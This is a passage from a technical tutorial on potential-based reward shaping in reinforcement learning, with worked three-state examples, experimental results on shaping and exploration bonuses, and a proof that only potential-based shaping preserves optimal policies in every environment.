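r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped learner's error equals the shaped learner's error, with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. Both learners therefore add the same amount to the same entry, so their tables still differ by Φ(s) after the step and, by induction, after every step.

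In the three-state environment, let α = 0.5 and let the shaped learner's initial values all be zero. The unshaped learner's initial values are 2 for both actions in start and 10 in middle.

| Experience | Shaped learner's error | Unshaped learner's error | New Q-value, shaped | New Q-value, unshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 7 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 = 7 | 0 + 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 7 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
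| middle to end | −4 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 = −4 | 6 + 0.9 · 0 − 10 = −4 | −2 | 8 |
| start to end | 3 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 = 3 | 5 + 0.9 · 0 − 2 = 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| start to middle | 7 + 0.9 · (−2) − 3.5 = 1.7 | 0 + 0.9 · 8 − 5.5 = 1.7 | 4.35 | 6.35 |

The potential thus acts as a first guess at the Q-values, and experience gradually corrects it.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because both learners must see the same sequence of samples. This objection is weaker for learners that store their Q-values in tables. Wiewiora's second theorem shows that if both learners choose actions based on the differences between the Q-values in a state, they choose each action with the same probability after the same experiences. Most common rules meet this condition, including the greedy rule, which takes the action with the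 highest Q-value, and the ε-greedy rule, which does the same except for an occasional random action. The learners may still differ by chance in a single run, but each possible run has the same probability for both.

Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms and recommends that designers who store value estimates in a table initialize it with the potential instead of changing the rewards. This is harder with a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state.

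The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow learning. If an agent's initial Q-values are too high, every action it tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to untried actions. If they are too low, the first tolerable action looks better than all the untried ones, and the agent may stay with it. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-finding tasks showing that search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when initial values are below the true ones, but only polynomially when they are too high and transitions are deterministic. A potential far below V* can therefore make the search very long, even though it does not change the optimal policy.

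### Experiments on the speed of learning

Ng and colleagues tested shaping in the two grids described above. In the plain grid, they compared an agent without shaping, one with the estimate of V* as its potential, and one with half that estimate. In the grid with flags, they compared no shaping with a rough estimate and a more finely tuned one. They report in their abstract that such potentials can reduce learning time substantially.

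Wiewiora's result helps explain the comparison in the plain grid. For a state eight squares from the goal, the full estimate is −10. If the Q-values start at 0, the three agents learn like unshaped agents that start from 0, −10 and −5 in that state. The half-sized potential is off by a factor of two but is still closer to the estimated value than 0 is. The grid was also a favourable test, because without walls the shortest path to the goal is as long as the number of squares to it along rows and columns.

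Even a perfect potential can fail if the initial Q-values do not suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learning agent in a grid of 25 by 25 squares with Φ = V*. The best actions then have a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one. With all Q-values starting at 1 or at −1, the agent did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. Starting from 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to settle, because untried actions had the same Q-value as the best ones. A starting value very close to 0 solved this. (The paper gives it as 0.01, but its own argument requires a value slightly below 0, so that the best action stands out after a single try.)

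The first correction shows why. If every entry starts at the same number q, trying an action raises its Q-value only if

R + F > (1 − γ)q

So whether a given shaping reward encourages the agent depends on both the starting value q and the task reward. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state, which lowers the shaping reward on each step between such states by (1 − γ)c. If ordinary steps have a task reward of r, the right constant is c = r/(1 − γ) − q. With this constant, the first update raises a Q-value exactly when the original shaping reward F is positive.

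By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shaped agent now learns like an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ). The second term is the value of receiving r forever. With r = −1 per step and γ = 0.95, it is −20, the value of never reaching the goal.

In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, Müller and Kudenko tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and for each one, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When each step gave a reward of −1, only the matching constant worked, and not in every run. The large negative potentials created a large bonus for ending an episode anywhere, and some agents kept returning to a place where time had once run out. The approach also worked with neural networks in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the agents learned the best policies when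 the shift added 1 to the reward for each ordinary step.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied how the choice of potential affects learning, and they registered their main comparisons before the runs. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by either a wall or a line of lava with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with a task reward of 0. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area. They learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly using estimated advantages.

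One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were scaled to equal −1 at the start. The study had 160 runs of 3 million steps each, with 10 runs per condition. The table shows the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training.

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
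|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat no shaping with both views, narrowly with the larger one (p = 0.0499) and more clearly with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Without shaping, agents with the larger view mostly failed because they never found the opening, which the shortest path goes through. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. In the wall task with the larger view, unshaped agents already did so well that shaping could add little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (p = 0.002), although it satisfies the theorem just as well as the shortest-path potential.

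These potentials come from a map of the whole grid, which the agents cannot see. The gain in the lava task may therefore come partly from the extra information, not just the timing of the rewards. The study also tested a single PPO configuration on two small tasks.

Shaping can also bring agents to more harm while they learn. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. Because both potentials are negative and terminal states have a potential of 0, a step into the lava earns a positive shaping reward. Over the whole episode, shaping gives the lava no advantage over the goal, but an agent early in training has not yet learned that.

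As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded progress along the straight line without penalizing retreat, as in the bicycle experiment. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all of their final test episodes contained loops.

Some agents with a proper potential also got stuck. In the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while the other 7 succeeded in at least 94% of the final tests. The reward for standing still may have been one cause. At the start, where Φ = −1, an agent that turns on the spot receives 0.99 · (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step. Discounted over an endless trajectory, this adds up to 1, the same total as for an agent that walks to the goal. Without discounting, the sum keeps growing, and in the failed runs an episode that ran out of time collected more total reward than one that reached the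 goal.

To test this explanation, the researchers added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Even so, 2 of 10 agents never learned. The researchers suggest that the agents' small view may make the shaped values too hard to estimate, or that PPO's rescaling of the rewards may interfere, but they tested neither idea.

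## Potentials that depend on the action or the time

In both proofs of sufficiency, every Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s). The best action doesn't change because this shift is the same for every action. If the potential also depends on the action, the sum of shaping rewards still telescopes, but the shift can differ between actions, so the best action can change. A potential that depends on the state and the time leaves the best action unchanged, since all actions available at a given time still shift equally.

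### Advice about actions

Advice about a task often concerns actions, such as "take the detour here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore gave each pair of state and action its own potential:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in s′, so the reward for a step depends on the agent's next choice. With bounded potentials and γ below 1, the sum along a trajectory telescopes to −Φ(s₀, a₀), so for every policy

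Q^π_shaped(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

But the agent chooses a₀, so it can reduce the deduction by taking an action with a lower potential. In the three-state environment, the original values are 5 for direct and 5.4 for detour. Suppose the designer tries to recommend the detour by giving it a potential of 1, with 0 everywhere else. The step to middle then has a shaping reward of 0.9 · 0 − 1 = −1.

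| Action in start | Original Q-value | Φ(start, a) | Shaped Q-value | Shaped Q-value + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| detour | 5.4 | 1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

An agent that takes the action with the highest shaped value now goes directly to end. The designer tried to recommend the detour but penalized it instead. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with a similar example. The designer could offset the penalty by also raising the potentials of the actions that follow, but that requires knowing the dynamics.

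The last column of the table shows the correction. If the agent picks the action with the highest sum of shaped value and potential, it compares the original values again. The Bellman proof shows that this rule must also govern the next action a′. Write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and let b be the best action in s′ in the original environment. Then Q*(s′, b) = Q̂(s′, b) + Φ(s′, b), and subtracting Φ(s, a) from both sides of the Bellman equation gives

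Q̂(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′, b) − Φ(s, a) + γQ̂(s′, b)]

This matches the shaped rewards only if the agent takes b in s′. Action b maximizes Q̂ + Φ but may not maximize Q̂, so an agent that ignores the correction may take a different action.

With the correction, the advice also has the intended effect early in training. The sum of the learned value and the potential behaves like the value table of an unshaped learner that starts from Φ(s, a). If all learned values start at 0, the sum is 0 for direct and 1 for detour, so the agent tries the detour first.

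### A potential that changes over time

A designer may want to revise the potential during training, for instance because the agent's own experience has improved the estimate of V*. Some researchers believed that an agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the optimal policies survive even if it never stops. Their shaping term uses the potential of each state at the time of the visit:

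F(s, t, s′, t + 1) = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

Shaping adds γΦ(s′, t + 1) when the agent arrives in s′ and subtracts Φ(s′, t + 1) when it leaves, so the terms cancel as before in the discounted sum. From state s at time t, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, t). The state and time are fixed before the agent chooses its action, so shaping changes the return of every available action by the same amount.

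The cancellation fails if a program reads both potentials at the start of each step. Suppose start has a potential of 2, end has 0, and the potential of middle rises from 10 to 20 while the agent is moving there.

| Potential of middle used on arrival | Reward, start to middle | Reward, middle to end | Shaped Q-value of detour | Shaped Q-value of direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new value, 20 | 0 + 18 − 2 = 16 | 6 − 20 = −14 | 16 − 12.6 = 3.4 | 3 |
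| old value, 10 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 | 6 − 20 = −14 | 7 − 12.6 = −5.6 | 3 |

With the old value, shaping adds a potential of 10 and later subtracts one of 20, so the detour looks worse than the direct route.

The same error can occur in agents that store past transitions and learn from them again. Bahrpeyma points out that the potentials no longer cancel if the program updates the arrival potential of a stored transition but keeps the old departure potential. Updating both gives an ordinary shaping term with the current potential, but the learner then has a new shaped problem after every revision. Bahrpeyma also requires a fixed bound on the potentials over all states and times, which rules out growth like that in the endless row.

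Devlin and Kudenko's equation compares actions at the same moment, but the entries in a Q-table may have been last updated at different moments. If the agent last updated the entry for direct when start had a potential of 2, and the entry for detour when start had a potential of 4, the table could contain 5 − 2 = 3 for direct and 5.4 − 4 = 1.4 for detour, which reverses their order. Devlin and Kudenko tested random potentials that never settle. This is a relatively easy case if the potentials have a fixed average, because they then lower both entries equally in the long run. A potential that drifts as the agent's behaviour changes could cause more trouble. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem concerns the decision problem, not any particular learning algorithm.

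A changing potential also breaks Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values. Suppose the potential of middle rises from 10 to 20 before the agent's first visit. A shaped learner whose Q-values start at 0 computes an error of 0.9 · 20 − 2 = 16 for the step to middle. An unshaped learner that started from the old potentials computes 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 7. The gaps between action values then differ for the two learners, so they may explore differently. Devlin and Kudenko expect this difference to be temporary for a single agent. When several agents learn together, it can affect which joint behaviour they settle on. The shaping still preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

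### An attempt to turn any reward into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions. They wanted a designer to be able to supply any reward function R† as advice, such as 1 point for every move right or down in a grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. Added directly, such a reward can trap the agent in a loop. They proposed that the agent learn a second table Φ alongside its Q-values, using the negative of the advice as the reward:

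Φ_{t+1}(s, a) = Φ_t(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ_t(s′, a′) − Φ_t(s, a)]

where β is a learning rate. The successive versions of this table serve as a potential that depends on both action and time:

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′, a′) − Φ_t(s, a)

Once the table has converged for a fixed policy, Φ(s, a) equals −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. The shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), therefore equals the designer's advice, R†(s, a), on average.

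For the guarantee, Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the shaping rewards from time 0 and obtained −Φ₀(s, a). If the table starts at zero, this shift is zero, and the agent would need no correction when choosing actions. In a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that received R† directly got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop, while the agent with the learned potential learned faster than an unshaped one. The agent with the learned potential also did best at balancing a pole on a cart. The advice was good in both tasks, so they did not test whether the agent would recover from bad advice.

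The two theoretical claims conflict. If F equals R† on average, the agent in effect learns from R + R†, so arbitrary advice can change the best action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, which Harutyunyan co-wrote, traces the error to the time index. A Q-value at time t covers the rewards from t onwards, and the shaping part of those rewards adds up to −Φ_t(s, a). The shift −Φ₀(s, a) is correct only for the first state and action of the run.

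Suppose an expert in the three-state environment wrongly advises the direct route with R†(start, direct) = 1. With β = 0.5, the potential of direct is 0 on the agent's first direct trip, −0.5 on the second and −0.75 on the third, and it approaches −1. The shaping reward for these trips is 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and it approaches 1. The total reward for the direct route therefore rises from 5 towards 6, and it exceeds the detour's 5.4 from the second trip onwards. Adding the current potential of −1 to the final value of 6 gives 5 again, which is less than the detour's 5.4.

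The team tested this in a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who gave 1 point for moves away from it. The original method did not find the optimal policy, even when the agent began with 50% random actions instead of 10%. The agent that added the current potential to its Q-values found it.

With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. The rewards use older potentials than the correction does, so the correction deducts too much while the potentials are still falling. In the three-state example, the first direct trip has a shaping reward of 0, but afterwards the potential of direct is −0.5. The correction then deducts 0.5 for a bonus the agent never received, which makes the action the expert recommended look worse.

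The team's remedy, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the rewards alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and Φ from the negated advice, and takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. In the example, if both tables are already accurate, the agent compares 5 + ξ with 5.4. It follows the bad advice while ξ is above 0.4 and takes the detour once ξ is lower. With C = 50, it takes the detour from the 32nd episode onward.

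PIES found the optimal policy in the small grid with bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in both grids and in pole balancing. But the team chose C to suit the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one in the small grid. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way. The guarantee is simple, because after ξ reaches 0 the agent acts on unshaped Q-values alone.

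### Bonuses for exploration

Many agents receive a bonus for exploring, known as intrinsic motivation. It might reward them for entering rarely visited states or for seeing something they failed to predict. Such a bonus depends on the agent's history and can distract the agent from the task. In one known failure, an agent keeps watching a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one.

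Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, allow the potential to depend on anything, including the agent's whole training history. In an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to

γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t

They prove that the optimal policies stay the same if, at every time t, this total has the same expected value for every action the agent could take. Either term may depend on the action, as long as the dependence cancels in the expected total.

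The potential form alone no longer guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies, because every sequence of bonuses can be written in that form. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from time t to the end of the episode. The bonus at time t is then U_t − γU_{t+1}, which has the potential form with Φ_t = −U_t. But this potential depends on what the agent does later, so it generally violates the condition.

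Forbes and colleagues restore the condition by changing the final reward. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual, but in place of a bonus on the last step it pays them all back with interest:

F′_{N−1} = −(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Suppose the step from middle to end has a task reward of 5 instead of 6, and the episode stops at end. The detour is then worth 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, less than the direct route's 5. A novelty bonus of 1 for entering middle would raise the detour's value to 5.5, and the agent would wrongly choose it. Subtracting 1/0.9 from the reward for the last step cancels the bonus, because that step is discounted by 0.9. The last step then has a reward of 5 − 1/0.9 ≈ 3.89, and the detour is again worth 1 + 0.9 · (5 − 1/0.9) = 4.5.

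At any point in the episode, the discounted sum of the remaining shaping rewards equals minus the sum of the bonuses the agent has already collected, each divided by the discount factor once for every step since it was collected. The agent's next action cannot change this sum, so the shift is again fixed before the agent acts. The proof assumes that no bonus depends on later actions. This holds for most exploration bonuses but not for empowerment, which rewards a state for how much influence the agent's future actions could have from there.

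A large deduction at the end of an episode can teach the agent, at least for a while, that late states are bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a normalized version, which subtracts the average bonus from each ordinary step to keep the expected final deduction near zero. In their main test, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for a state was a constant divided by the number of visits to that state in the episode. The table gives the number of training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal and, in brackets, the average episode length afterwards.

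| Bonus constant, discount factor | Normalized repayment | Bonus without repayment | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.99 | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.46 million (37.3) | 2.95 million (35.9) |
| 0.02, 0.995 | 1.67 million (51.8) | 2.88 million (60.5) | did not learn |
| 0.025, 0.995 | 1.26 million (51.2) | 6.07 million (62.0) | did not learn |

The repayment method helped most in the settings where the plain bonus often changed the optimal policy. It slowed learning slightly with the smallest bonus, perhaps because the agent learned to ignore the bonus before solving the task. Without normalization, the method failed in both settings with a discount factor of 0.995.

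Generalized reward matching, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, can subtract each bonus after a chosen delay instead of waiting until the end of the episode. The optimal policies stay the same if it subtracts every bonus in full by the end of the episode and never before the agent receives it.

Bahrpeyma also describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, such as the number of different states it has ever entered. If a potential never falls and has an upper limit, as this number does, then for any tolerance there is a point in training after which an optimal policy for the shaped rewards is guaranteed to be within that tolerance of the original optimum. By then, the agent has too little left to discover for the bonus to outweigh the task's own rewards.

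### When the shift may depend on the action

All of these guarantees depend on shaping every action by the same amount, or on having no shaping in the end. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, show that a single task requires only that the best actions remain tied and every other action remain worse. If a bonus adds 1 to the detour's 5.4 and nothing to the direct route's 5, the detour is still the best choice.

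Their proof that the wider class exists uses the harmless doubling of the task reward, F = R. The sum of these shaping rewards depends on the agent's actions, so reward matching cannot produce it. (The necessity half of the theorem does not rule this term out, because it changes with R.)

Their method, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only where it would change the ranking of actions. The agent estimates the value of the task reward and the bonus separately. ADOPS lowers the bonus for an action that is worse for the task just enough to keep its total below that of the better choice, and raises the bonus for a good action where necessary. Suppose direct earns a bonus of 1 and the detour earns none, giving totals of 6 and 5.4. The detour is better for the task, so ADOPS cuts the bonus for direct to slightly less than 0.4. A method based on repayment would cancel the whole bonus.

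However, the correction shrinks the detour's margin over direct. The margin is 0.4 with a state potential, but after the correction it is only ε, a small constant in the method that was set to one ten-millionth in the experiments. A slight error in the learned values could then make the agent choose direct and lose 0.4 in the original environment.

Forbes and colleagues prove two versions of the guarantee. The ideal version uses the optimal values of the task, which an agent has only once it has solved the task. The practical version uses the values of the current policy, and its proof assumes that these values are accurate and that training converges only to stable policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives another policy that the agent would prefer under any mixture of the two. The proof shows what the agent will have learned if training converges in this way,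 but it does not show that training will converge. However, it does not require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions.

The researchers tested the methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling an early bonus at the end of the longest episodes requires a subtraction more than 10¹⁹ times as large as the bonus. Agents with this subtraction soon stopped moving and never scored. Reward matching worked best with a delay of a single step, but even then it did worse than the uncorrected bonus. PIES did well at first, then declined as its weight approached zero.

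All three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the uncorrected bonus. The clearest gain came from a version that phases in the correction during training, once the value estimates are more reliable (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method).

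## A bonus for visiting one state: the proof of necessity

ADOPS can make a bonus safe because it adjusts the bonus to the task. A fixed shaping term adds the same amounts whatever the task is, and under the necessity half of the theorem, it is safe in every environment only if it is potential-based.

Suppose a designer wants the agent to visit middle and adds a bonus of 3 for the step from start to middle. The shaping term is 0 for every other transition. The task's own reward is 1.5 for the direct step from start to end and 0 for every other transition.

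| Action in start | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| detour | 0 | 3 |

The only optimal policy in the original environment goes directly to end, but the only optimal policy in the shaped environment takes the detour. An agent that learns perfectly from the shaped rewards therefore earns no reward from the original task.

A large bonus for reaching middle is not harmful in itself. With potentials of 2, 10 and 0, the step to middle had a shaping reward of 7, but the best action stayed the same because the agent lost 10 when it left. In this example, the agent gets a bonus of 3 for reaching middle and loses none of it when it leaves.

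No potential can produce this bonus. The repeated move in end has a shaping reward of 0, so 0.9 · Φ(end) − Φ(end) = 0, which gives Φ(end) = 0. The steps from start to end and from middle to end also have a shaping reward of 0, so Φ(start) and Φ(middle) are 0. But then the step from start to middle would have a shaping reward of 0 instead of 3. To make the bonus safe, the designer could set Φ(middle) = 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33. This keeps the bonus of 3 for the step from start to middle and subtracts 3.33 for the step from middle to end.

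### What the proof has to supply

To prove necessity, for every shaping term that is not potential-based, not just one, we must find transition dynamics T and a task reward R for which no policy is optimal in both the original and the shaped environment.

To show that the two environments share no optimal policy, it is enough to find one state in which they have no best action in common, because an optimal policy must pick a best action in every state. This also covers policies that choose at random, which are optimal only if every action they might choose is a best one. States that play no part in the construction can all lead to the end state with a task reward of 0.

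The agent needs at least two actions, because with only one action there is only one policy, and no bonus can change which policy is optimal.

The freedom to choose the dynamics matters because an unsafe term can be harmless in a particular environment. Take a term that adds 1 for the step from start to middle and subtracts 1 for the step from start to end. If every action in start leads to middle or end with equal probability, and nothing else has a shaping reward, the term adds 0 on average to every action. Rewards for impossible transitions can even change arbitrarily, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes. If one action leads to middle for certain and another to end, the same term favours the first action by 2. Bahrpeyma accordingly limits the necessity claim to designers who assume nothing further about transitions or rewards. (A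 designer who knows some of the walls in a grid has less uncertainty than this, but may still have to use a potential.)

Teaching versions of the theorem often leave out the proof of necessity. Klassen proves only sufficiency, and Parr states necessity in one line. The proof below assumes γ < 1 and deals first with bonuses that depend on the action, then with those that depend only on the two states.

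### Bonuses that depend on the action

Suppose F pays different amounts for two actions, a and b, that lead from the same state s to the same next state s′. Let a be the action with the larger bonus, and let d be the difference:

d = F(s, a, s′) − F(s, b, s′) > 0

F cannot be potential-based, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the same for both actions. To construct a case where shaping fails, we can choose dynamics under which both actions always lead from s to s′, and set the task reward to 0 for a and d/2 for b.

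Both actions lead to s′, so the value of s′ does not affect which is better. In the original environment, b is better by d/2. Shaping raises the reward for a by d relative to b, so in the shaped environment a is better by d − d/2 = d/2. The argument also holds if s′ = s, because both actions then return the agent to s.

The earlier example with "left" and "right" had this form. The bonus was 2 for left and 1 for right, so d was 1, and the task reward of 0.5 for right was d/2.

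If the agent has other actions, one of them could be the best in both environments, and the two would then share an optimal action. To prevent this, we make each of these actions lead to s′ too, with a task reward so low that the action is worse than a and b with or without its bonus. In the same example, suppose a third action, "up", has a bonus of 10. With a task reward of −20, it adds −20 in the original environment and −10 in the shaped one, so it is the worst action in both.

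### The only possible potential

We still need to handle terms that give the same bonus for every action that leads from s to s′. We can write these as F(s, s′), leaving out the action.

Choose any state as a reference state and call it e. It will later play the part of end, where the agent stays forever. Staying there may have a shaping reward of its own, F(e, e), which the agent would collect at every step. To remove it, subtract this constant from the shaping reward of every transition:

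G(s, s′) = F(s, s′) − F(e, e)

The subtraction does not affect whether the term is potential-based, because for γ below 1 a constant is itself potential-based. Write c for F(e, e) and give every state the potential −c/(1 − γ). The shaping reward for every transition is then

γ · (−c/(1 − γ)) + c/(1 − γ) = c

With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 in every state gives a bonus of 1 on every step. Adding two potentials adds their shaping terms, so F is potential-based exactly when G is.

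Now suppose that some potential Φ produces G. Since G(e, e) = 0, we have γΦ(e) − Φ(e) = 0, and therefore Φ(e) = 0. The step from any state s to e then has the shaping reward γ · 0 − Φ(s), which must equal G(s, e). This leaves only one possibility:

Φ(s) = −G(s, e)

Jenner and colleagues also start from a state e with a self-loop and use the loop's reward to determine the state's potential. In terms of F, their formula is Φ(e) = −F(e, e)/(1 − γ). Since any state can serve as the reference, the shaping reward for standing still in a state determines its potential. With potentials of 2, 10 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards for standing still are −0.2 in start, −1 in middle and 0 in end, and dividing them by −0.1 recovers the potentials.

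### The route discrepancy

The candidate potential has to give the right shaping reward for every pair of states. For the step from s to s′, it gives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = G(s, e) − γG(s′, e)

The route discrepancy Δ is the actual shaping reward G(s, s′) minus this number:

Δ = G(s, s′) + γG(s′, e) − G(s, e)

If Δ is 0 for every pair, the candidate produces G, and F is potential-based. So if F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for at least one pair.

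The formula compares two routes from s to e. The first two terms are the discounted shaping reward for going by way of s′, and the last is the shaping reward for going directly. Written with F instead of G, the discrepancy is

Δ = F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e) − F(s, e) − γF(e, e)

The term γF(e, e) appears because the direct route reaches e one step earlier, so the agent collects one extra reward for staying there.

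With e = end, the bonus of 3 for reaching middle has Δ = 3 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 3 for the pair start and middle. The shaping term with potentials of 2, 10 and 0 has Δ = 7 − 9 + 2 − 0 = 0. A bonus of 1 on every step has Δ = 1 + 0.9 − 1 − 0.9 = 0. Without the last term in Δ, the constant bonus would give 0.9 and wrongly appear unsafe.

The formula also gives a designer a simple test that doesn't require the dynamics or the task. For a table of shaping rewards over 100 states, a program picks one reference state, checks that the rewards don't depend on the action, and computes Δ for each of the 10,000 pairs of states.

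### Building the environment

Suppose a pair has Δ ≠ 0, and suppose first that s, s′ and e are three different states. We can build the three-state environment with s as start, s′ as middle and e as end. All actions in s′ and e lead to e. Any further actions in s can copy the direct action's next state and task reward. They also have the same shaping reward, because F no longer depends on the action.

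The task reward is Δ/2 for the direct step and 0 for every other transition. This gives four Q-values in s.

| Action in s | Original Q-value | Q-value shaped with G |
|---|---|---|
| direct | Δ/2 | G(s, e) + Δ/2 |
| detour | 0 | G(s, s′) + γG(s′, e) = G(s, e) + Δ |

Moving G(s, e) to the other side of the definition of Δ gives the equation in the last cell. Using F instead of G raises both shaped values by F(e, e)/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the constant forever, so their difference stays the same.

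If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in the original environment, and the detour is better by Δ/2 in the shaped one. If Δ is negative, the task reward of Δ/2 is a penalty for the direct step, so the detour is better in the original environment and the direct route is better in the shaped one. In either case, no policy is optimal in both environments.

A term that assigns a shaping reward to every transition shows how the parts fit together. Let F be 4 for the step from start to middle, −2 from middle to end, 1 from start to end and 0.5 for the repeated move in end. With γ = 0.9, the discrepancy is

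Δ = 4 + 0.9 · (−2) − 1 − 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.75

so the direct step has a task reward of 0.375. The repeated move gives end a shaped value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

| Action in start | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.375 | 0.375 + 1 + 0.9 · 5 = 5.875 |
| detour | 0 | 4 − 1.8 + 0.81 · 5 = 6.25 |

The direct route is better by 0.375 before shaping and worse by 0.375 afterwards.

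### Pairs that form a loop

For the pair (s, s′) with Δ ≠ 0, the states s, s′ and e may not all be different. The pair cannot have s′ = e, because the discrepancy would then be G(s, e) + γG(e, e) − G(s, e), which is 0. But it may have s = s′ or s = e. In either case, the agent can return to the state where it made its choice and choose again, so the environment needs a loop.

Suppose the only shaping reward is a bonus of 1 for standing still in start. With end as the reference state, every pair has Δ = 0 except start with itself, which has Δ = 1. Build an environment in which one action leads from start to end and another keeps the agent in start. For any state s, the discrepancy

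Δ = G(s, s) + γG(s, e) − G(s, e)

is what the agent gains from shaping if it stays once before it leaves, compared with leaving immediately. If it never leaves, it gains Δ at every step, for a total of Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ).

The simplest choice here is to put the task reward on the loop, with −Δ/2 for staying and 0 for leaving. Compared with leaving at that moment, each stay changes the return by −Δ/2 in the original environment and by Δ/2 in the shaped one. Repeated stays make the total change larger in magnitude but don't change its sign.

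| Action in start | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| leave | 0 | 0 |
| stay | −0.5 | 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 |

In the original environment the agent should leave at once, and in the shaped one it should never leave.

For a pair that begins in e, suppose the only shaping reward is a bonus of 2 for the step from end to middle. Now end cannot be an absorbing state. Let the agent choose there between staying and making a round trip to middle and back. Since G(e, e) = 0, the discrepancy is

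Δ = G(e, s′) + γG(s′, e)

which is the discounted shaping reward of one round trip. In the example it is 2. Set the task reward to −Δ/2 for the first step of the trip and to 0 otherwise.

In the original environment, staying is worth 0 and a trip is worth −1. In the shaped environment, every trip gives a reward of 1. A trip takes two steps, so an endless series of trips is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. Staying for one step first delays the trips and lowers the value to about 4.74, so the best action has again changed, this time from staying to making a trip.

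If Δ is negative, both constructions work in the opposite direction. The task reward of −Δ/2 makes the loop worthwhile in the original environment, and adding the shaping term makes it a loss.

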